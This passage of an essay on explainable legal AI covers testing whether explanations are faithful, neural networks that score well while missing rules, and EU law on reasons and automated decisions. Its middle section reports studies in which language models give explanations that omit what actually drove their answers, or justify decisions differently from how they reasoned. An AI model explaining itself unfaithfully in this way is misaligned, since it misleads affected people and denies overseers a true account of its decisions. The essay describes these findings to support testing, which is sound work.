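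*Argumentation-Based Explainability* favours arguments because they show how the two sides answer each other. That suits law, but such an explanation can still misreport how the arguments stand, as the paper's example of a road accident illustrates. A car hits a child who is crossing on a red light. The driver's claim that the child was at fault fails because the argument that he was speeding is unanswered. The claim that the driver was at fault depends on whether he was distracted or reacted as well as he could, and these two arguments attack each other.

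*Argumentation-Based Explainability* finds for the child because that side has the larger set of acceptable arguments. But Dung's model doesn't choose between sets of arguments by their size. It also permits a position in which the driver reacted well and neither party's claim succeeds. An accurate explanation would show that the outcome depends on a disputed fact.

### Predicting what a change will do

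If an explanation is faithful, removing a value that it says decided the case should change the result, and changing a fact that it says played no part should not. A tester can write down the predictions that the trace implies, make each change, and rerun the program. The table shows some predictions for *Young* and for an ambulance on an emergency call under the city's original ranking of life, safety and quiet.

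| Change | *Young* | Ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two values in the ranking | Productivity and less litigation: Hitchens still wins | Life and safety: the driver now owes a fine |
| Remove a value | Less litigation: the case is tied | Life: the driver now owes a fine |
| Vary an irrelevant fact | The fishermen's names: no change | The ambulance's colour: no change |

The test is whether the result of a swap matches the prediction, which may be that the outcome stays the same. Productivity is on both sides in *Young*, so its rank is irrelevant. A program that reversed its decision after the swap would be using something its trace doesn't show.

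A program that only applies written rules should pass these tests, because its trace is the actual derivation of its decision. The tests are more useful when a language model reads the documents or writes the letter, so the tester should start from the original incident report and check the final letter. If the city swaps the ranking of life and safety and the letter still cancels the fine for the same stated reason, the model is probably ignoring the ranking. With a program like VJAP, whose learned weights vary between runs, the tester should also relearn the weights and check whether the explanation still holds.

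### Accurate networks that missed the rules

Ordinary accuracy figures are a poor substitute for these tests. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, demonstrated this with an invented welfare benefit for pensioners visiting a spouse in hospital. Applicants had to meet six conditions:

- be at least 60 if a woman, or 65 if a man
- have paid four of the last five contributions
- be married to the patient
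- not be absent from the UK
- have no more than £3,000 in capital
- live near the hospital if the spouse was an in-patient, or far from it if the spouse was an out-patient

He generated 2,400 training cases, half of them eligible, and added 52 irrelevant attributes to the 12 that mattered. Three neural networks of different depths then classified 2,000 new cases with accuracies of 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75%.

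To see what the networks had learned about age, Bench-Capon gave them cases that met every other condition and varied the applicant's age from 0 to 100. Two awarded the benefit at almost any age. The third took age into account, but its thresholds were far too low, and those for men and women were 15 years apart instead of five. All three ignored the condition about distance.

They could do this because an ineligible applicant usually failed several conditions at once. Of the 1,200 ineligible cases, 200 were designed to fail each condition. A network that knew four conditions would catch 800 cases directly. Each of those four conditions would also catch, by chance, about half of whatever remained of the other 400:

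800 + 200 + 100 + 50 + 25 = 1,175

That leaves 25 errors in 2,400 cases, or about 99% accuracy. When ineligible applicants failed only one condition, the networks' accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%.

Bench-Capon then retrained the networks on cases of this harder kind. The simplest network now responded to age and distance, but it still accepted women at 45 and men at 50, so it had learned the rule imperfectly. It scored 99.25% on the original test, the same as before retraining, so scores on that test could not distinguish the two versions.

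Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software. They ran each version 50 times and built separate test sets for the age and distance conditions. These are the rounded average accuracies for the network with one hidden layer:

| Training cases | Original test | Single-failure test | Age condition | Distance condition |
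|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 original | 99% | 72% | 52% | 50% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96% | 91% | 86% | 86% |
| 50,000 original | 99.8% | 81% | 60% | 64% |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.6% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

The first network scored below 57.5% on the age test, which is the score a program would get by rejecting every applicant. More data helped, but the networks learned more about these conditions from 2,400 well-chosen cases than from 50,000 of the original kind.

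Steging and colleagues also tested networks on Dutch tort law, which requires someone to repair damage only if, among other things, the wrongful act is imputable to them. They represented the law with ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 cases scored 98% to 99% on an ordinary test. But they report that when imputability was the only missing condition, the deepest network wrongly imposed liability 87.5% of the time. Their overall accuracy figures for these cases suggest a lower rate, between about half and three quarters, which would still be alarming for defendants.

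Their general method is to check that a system is accurate, have experts design cases that isolate each condition, and compare the results with what the law requires. This works only if someone already knows the conditions. In a commentary on the 1993 paper, Verheij concludes that patterns in decisions do not determine the rules behind them. He also discusses the legal scholar Dan Hunter's objection that the experiment wasn't really about law because the networks only had to recover rules that a programmer had written. Verheij partly agrees, since the data contained no landmark precedents, new circumstances or values. But the simplicity makes the result more worrying, because the networks missed conditions that were fixed and undisputed, and a value that courts apply unevenly would be harder to learn.

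A city that has written down its preferences knows what its program should do. It can generate cases in which only the crowd or only the patient's condition changes, and check each preference separately.

### Language models and the values they state

A language model's explanation of its values may be fluent but inaccurate. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) presents VALDI, a framework for comparing the values a model endorses with those in its advice. It contains 4,941 scenarios in which someone asks for guidance. For each scenario, the model first states whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values. It then answers the person directly, and separately answers after four steps of written reasoning. Other language models identify the values in the replies.

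A score of 1 means a perfect match between stated values and advice, and random labels score about 0.3. On a sample of 500 scenarios, GPT-4o scored 0.453 when it answered directly and 0.415 when it reasoned first. Reasoning also lowered the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, but it raised Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.477 to 0.498. Values such as achievement and power often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its reply.

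Some of this gap may be harmless, because the scoring treats a value that the reply doesn't mention as neutral. A model that endorses five values and gives short, sensible advice about two of them therefore scores lower. The models that identified the values also agreed only moderately with human annotators (a kappa of about 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement). Still, the results are a good reason not to accept a model's list of values as an account of what shaped its answer.

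Rakshit and colleagues got larger improvements from rewriting the final reply than from correcting the reasoning. Rewriting the reply may be useful in an advice service, but for a legal decision it is an output filter. It can make the letter agree with the city's values without changing the original ground of the decision.

A model may also change its argument between deciding and explaining. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas and classified the type of argument in their reasoning and in their later justification. The two types differed in at least 20% of dilemmas for every model whose reasoning the researchers could examine. A single model classified the arguments, so some differences may be noise. The models also defended their reasoning better than their justifications when other models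 questioned them, which suggests that a city should keep the reasoning as well as the letter justifying its decision.

Training a model to argue well may not solve the problem. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, in this way at Google DeepMind. They took 156 dilemmas from classic literature and used a solver to check that nobody could fulfil both duties in any of them. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt, compared every pair in both orders, and received a reward for the arguments it had judged better.

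| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options switch places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The order of the options is irrelevant, so the model improved on one of the tests a legal system should pass. It also used "must" and "should" more often. But it still sided with the narrator in almost half the cases, and it got slightly worse at judging fables. A tester who varied only the order would have concluded that training had improved the model's moral judgement. In the park example, the equivalent mistake would be to shuffle the paragraphs of an incident report without checking whether the driver's angry email affects the result.

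### What judges leave out

Human judges don't always report what influenced their decisions either. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave just over 30 US federal judges nearly an hour to decide an appeal from a war crimes tribunal. The defendant had helped an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether his help had to be specifically directed at the crimes. Some judges received a precedent that favoured upholding his conviction, and others one that favoured reversing it. The researchers also varied whether the defendant regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse.

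The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 per cent. Their written reasons discussed precedent, other legal points and policy, but did not mention the defendant's character.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran the same experiment 100 times with GPT-4o. It followed the precedent much more than the judges did, and the defendant's character had no significant effect on its decisions. When the precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o always upheld the conviction, while the judges upheld it 40% of the time. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for the judges. Three judges wrote reasons that supported the opposite of their decision, which GPT-4o never did.

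GPT-4o's explanations therefore look faithful in not mentioning sympathy, but the model worked from summaries of the longest documents because it could not process the full case file. Posner and Saran think the summaries may have removed some of the subtler cues. Among the newer models that read the full file, half of the test runs showed some effect of sympathy, including one in the opposite direction. A small change to the prompt also made GPT-4o's explanations unfaithful. When asked to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, it responded to the defendant's character, but its explanations still didn't mention this.

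The evidence about judges is also mixed. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), 61 federal judges decided which state's law applied to a car accident. Sympathy had no detectable effect on their decisions, and the law had little. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports that the judges reached the legally correct answer 52% of the time, while GPT-5 did so in every run. Some of the judges' departures from that answer may have been legitimate, because one of the two legal tests left room for discretion.

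### Whether the human standard is enough

These experiments support an argument for holding machines only to the human standard. Courts accept a judge's reasons if they are legally sound, without investigating her motives, and an appeal court can correct them if they aren't. A city that rejected a program for giving unfaithful explanations might hand its cases to officials who are no more candid and follow the law less often. The human standard seems right for justification.

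It is less convincing as a standard for explanation, because a program is much easier to test than a judge. A judge can decide a case afresh only once, so Spamann and Klöhn had to compare groups of judges and could not tell which individuals sympathy had influenced. A city can run the same case through its program repeatedly, changing one fact to see how the result changes. If the city can easily find out that its letters omit the real reason for a fine, the difficulty of discovering judges' motives is a poor excuse for not checking.

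A hidden preference also reaches more cases in a program than in a single judge. A judge's sympathy affects the cases she hears, and her colleagues may lean the other way. A program used in every office applies the same preference in every case, although one correction can also fix all of them. Posner and Saran add that an AI judge built to imitate human judges fully would decide cases for one reason and give a different one in its opinions. They find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting that.

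Testing is limited because people must think of the right things to vary and repeat the tests whenever the model changes. But it gives the city a workable rule. Whatever the law requires its letters to contain, the city should describe a letter as an explanation of how the program decided only if the letter comes from the trace and the system has passed its tests. Otherwise, an official should review the case, decide whether the fine is lawful, and sign the reasons as her own.

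## Meeting legal duties to give reasons and allow challenge

In Europe, administrative law generally requires an authority to justify its decisions, and data protection law can separately require it to explain how an automated decision came about. An official who reviews a driver's fine and signs the reasons as her own has justified it, but the authority can still breach data protection law if its letter doesn't explain what the program did with the driver's case.

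### What courts and public bodies owe

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights refers to "the obligation of the administration to give reasons for its decisions". The article binds the EU's own institutions, and national laws impose similar duties on national authorities. Dutch law, for example, requires an authority to base its decision on sound reasons and to state them when it announces the decision. A court can then check the facts, the rule and the authority's reasons for any choice the rule left open. If a program made that choice by ranking values, the court needs to know where the ranking came from.

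Judges owe at least as much. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, start from the principle that every step of a judicial decision must be "justifiable and controllable", so that the parties, higher courts and the public can check it. They then set out what generative AI would have to do before a judge could rely on it:

- Find the right law, including which court has jurisdiction, which country's law governs the dispute, and which version of a statute was in force at the time.
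- Argue from legal sources according to their authority, starting with the wording and the legislature's purpose.
- Separate the binding rule in a precedent from the judges' incidental remarks, and compare the facts of two cases on the points that matter legally.
- Apply open terms such as "reasonable", and deal with provisions that conflict.
- Apply the burden of proof when the evidence is too weak to settle the facts.

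The second requirement affects anyone who takes values from a statute's history. If parliament amends a government bill in a way that changes its stated purpose, the reasoning in the committee's report replaces the reasoning in the bill. A designer who cites only the bill could encode a purpose that parliament abandoned.

Linna and Linna also point out that a judge, unlike a scholar, may not leave a question open. Several of the methods for ranking values return "undecided" when no precedent settles the question. A program can properly return that result, but a court cannot give it to the parties, so a judge must then decide.

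Linna and Linna tested no systems, and their view of what language models cannot do dates from August 2025, so it is less useful now than their list of requirements. They recommend AI as an assistant in simple, repetitive cases and as a "sparring partner" for experts in complex ones. They also think a language model combined with written rules could represent the hierarchy of legal norms, but that writing down every rule and exception in a legal system would be a monumental task. Doing this for a single benefit scheme would be much more manageable.

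### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A public body will usually rely on an authorising law, which must contain suitable safeguards.

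An authority cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an official approve everything the program proposes. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require the reviewer to have the competence and authority to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

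Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The CJEU interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency pleaded trade secrecy and lost in court in 2019, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that CK already had enough information.

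The agency had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score showing very good credit, although the operator had turned her down as a bad risk.

When CK challenged the city's refusal, the Viennese court appointed an expert. He wanted the agency to disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her verify this, he also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

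The CJEU instead required the agency to explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data. CK needs to understand the reasons for the decision before she can contest it, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The complexity of the processing does not excuse the agency from explaining it. For a credit profile, the CJEU suggested that a national court might accept an explanation of the extent to which different data would have changed the result.

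The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. The agency must explain any difference between its real assessment and the "equal weighting" it described.

This standard allows opaque systems, because methods such as LORE can still find the changes that would reverse a result. But it makes them harder to defend, because the operator must also identify the principles behind the result. If the system encodes values explicitly, the operator can take those principles from the trace. Sending the person the whole trace, however, would fail for the same reason as sending her the algorithm.

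The CJEU also held that when an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, the company must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much to disclose. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because EU law requires the interests to be weighed case by case and a member state may not fix the result in advance. An agency that buys its program from a private supplier should therefore make sure the contract lets it disclose how the program works.

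### Courts and benefits under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes extra duties on high-risk systems. Annex III includes among these the systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts. Recital 61 cites the risks of bias, error and opacity as reasons for this classification, and adds that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity".

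Systems for routine cases can also be high-risk. The European Commission's examples include a tool that drafts decisions in small claims, because its work is close to the decision. Systems that handle Linna and Linna's "simple, repetitive cases" could therefore carry the full set of duties. Annex III also covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services. A city's program for fining drivers may well fall outside both categories, because the city is not a court and is not granting a benefit. The Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

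The Act can apply to programs that use written rules instead of machine learning. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirm that it covers logic- and knowledge-based systems, including expert systems. However, recital 12 excludes systems that only execute rules defined by people. A program that builds arguments and determines which ones win probably does more than execute such rules, but a simple eligibility checklist may not.

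Article 13, one of the three articles that matter most here, requires a high-risk system to come with instructions for use and to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it properly. It gives nothing directly to the person who loses the case.

Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

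Article 86 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. If she asks, the organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the "main elements of the decision taken". This helps when an official made the final decision and the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions do not apply. Recital 171 uses narrower wording than the article, referring to decisions based "mainly" on the output. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

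Published sources disagree about when these articles apply, partly because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved several dates in July 2026. The amended text gives these:

| Provision | Date of application |
|---|---|
| The Act in general, including Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for systems listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
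| Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* gives 2 August 2027 as the date for Article 86, which does not match this text. The Commission's FAQ page gives 31 December 2030 for older public systems, but the regulation takes precedence over a web page.

Article 86 may have little practical effect yet. The rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Even then, under Article 111(2), the Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already in service only if the design of those systems changes significantly, although public authorities have a separate 2030 deadline. A court might read these provisions more generously, but an applicant at the end of 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR and national law.

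### Does EU law favour arguments?

*Argumentation-Based Explainability* contends that explanations in the form of arguments fit EU law best. The GDPR lets people contest automated decisions, and the AI Act calls for transparency to be built into a system from the start. An argument shows what supports a conclusion and what could defeat it, and a program can give a judge a detailed version and an applicant a simple one. The paper also claims that explanations based on examples or rules "cannot be challenged" and so do not comply with the law.

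That last claim is wrong, because none of these provisions requires a formal argument, and the GDPR lets a person contest the decision whatever form the explanation takes. An applicant who reads "you were refused because your form was late" can reply that it was on time, or that the deadline didn't apply to her. The CJEU's suggestion about different data describes a counterfactual explanation, which the paper classifies as example-based. A large diagram of arguments and attacks could also fail the requirement to be concise.

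The paper is more persuasive about what helps people in practice, since an applicant can see from a record of arguments why her objection failed. But a clear argument can rest on an unlawful ranking of values. Austria had a statutory rule that openly put trade secrets above access. The rule failed because it settled in advance a conflict that EU law leaves to be decided case by case. A benefits agency that openly ranked administrative savings above equal treatment could have the same problem, however well it recorded its reasoning.

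The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows that both hidden and visible rules can do harm. The tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments, pushing many into serious debt. A self-learning model had helped to select applications for closer checks. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model's use of whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a risk indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. Parents who did not know about the indicator could not object to it. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned a month later.

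Disclosing the indicator would have exposed the discrimination much earlier, but it would not have solved the other problems. Parents who could not show that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs often had to repay the entire allowance, even when the missing amount was small. This strict reading of the law was publicly known, and the highest administrative court accepted it until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could consider the consequences for parents. A program that encoded the earlier reading would have produced an accurate trace of each decision, even those that ruined families.

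### A benefit refusal as a file

Suppose a country has a Heating Allowance Act that pays €600 each winter to households below an income limit. Marta applies, and on 2 March the office asks her for proof of income. The proof arrives on 20 April. She explains that she spent ten days in hospital in March. The program proposes a refusal, but it has no preference that covers hospital stays, so it refers her explanation to an official.

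| Entry | What Marta's file contains | Duty it helps to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Proof due by 1 April, received 19 days late; income €1,900 a month, against a subsistence level of €1,500; ten days in hospital; source document for each | Duty to give reasons; access to her data under GDPR Article 15 |
| Rule | Section 4: proof within 30 days. Section 9: the office may accept late proof if a refusal would be unreasonable | Duty to give reasons |
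| Values and sources | Adequate heating, from the Act's purpose clause; equal treatment of applicants, from the constitution and a court ruling on deadlines | Duty to give reasons |
| Ordering | Heating first if income is below subsistence level, otherwise equal treatment first; a published policy choice that the minister approved under section 9 | Duty to give reasons; "principles actually applied" under GDPR Article 15(1)(h) |
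| Alternatives rejected | Accept the proof because of hardship: income too high. Extend the deadline by the ten days in hospital: still nine days late | Duty to give reasons; what would have changed the result |
| Program's role | Compared the dates and income, applied the ordering, proposed a refusal and referred the hospital stay | AI Act Article 86; GDPR Article 15(1)(h) if the decision counts as solely automated |
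| Human reviewer | A named official with power to grant the allowance, and her reasons for refusing the longer extension | AI Act Article 14; evidence on whether GDPR Article 22 applies |
| Route of appeal | Objection to the office within six weeks, then the administrative court | The right to contest; the Charter's right to an effective remedy |

The values come from a record that lists a source and an approver for each entry, like the one the city kept for its park rules. Marta's letter doesn't need all of this. It could read: "We refused your allowance because your proof of income arrived 19 days late. We can accept late proof in cases of hardship, but your income is above the limit for this. We considered extending the deadline by the ten days you spent in hospital, but your proof would still have been nine days late. Our program checked the dates and your income and proposed a refusal.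 An official considered your hospital stay and made the decision. You can object within six weeks, and you can ask for the full file."

If her doctor confirms that she needed two more weeks to recover at home, she can use the letter to argue for a similar extension, which would have meant her proof was on time. That argument would have been much harder to find if the letter had mentioned only the deadline.

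The hospital stay is also health data, one of the GDPR's special categories. Article 22(4) allows solely automated decisions to use such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and requires suitable safeguards in both cases. This is another reason to send Marta's explanation to a person.

### Discretion, mandate and deference

Under section 9, the office *may* accept late proof. If a program decides this with a fixed ordering, a lawyer could object that the office has fettered its discretion, meaning that it has bound itself to a rule where the law requires a judgement on each case. English law lets an authority adopt a policy as long as it remains willing to listen to someone with something new to say. In a 1970 case, a ministry had refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25. A company that had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders,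 at about £20 each, challenged the policy. The House of Lords upheld it because the ministry had been prepared to consider the company's arguments.

A fixed ordering can be lawful on the same terms. The office must let applicants give reasons that the program does not recognise, and the official who reads them must have real power to depart from the ordering. The objection is stronger against a system that accepts only the fields on a form, because Marta could not have mentioned the hospital. The objection doesn't arise where the statute leaves no discretion. Where EU law requires a case-by-case balance, a default ordering is riskier, and the office should have an official reconsider it in every case.

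Another objection is that whoever writes the ordering makes policy without a mandate. Officials have long filled gaps in statutes with internal guidance, and a written ordering is easier to find and criticise than an office's habits. But an ordering that settles every claim in the country is close to legislation. The minister's approval in Marta's file answers the objection only if section 9 gives the minister power to set such a policy. If it doesn't, publishing the ordering won't supply that power, and parliament has to decide the policy.

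The safeguard in both answers is a human reviewer, who may simply defer to the machine. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how the Act tries to prevent this deference, called automation bias. The problem has long been known in aviation, and it is the only cognitive bias the Act names, though the legislative history does not explain why. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's division of responsibility between the companies that provide systems and the organisations that use them does not match the causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but being aware of a bias doesn't remove it, and the provider cannot reduce an official's caseload.

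Besides warning its staff, the office could have reviewers read the applicant's letter and record a provisional view before they see the program's proposal. Managers could also count how often reviewers overrule the program. A rate near zero might mean that the program is nearly always right or that nobody is checking carefully, so managers should occasionally add invented files with a planted error and see which reviewers notice. If reviewers miss most of these errors, the office will find it hard to argue that a person decided Marta's case, and it should expect to have to follow the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions.
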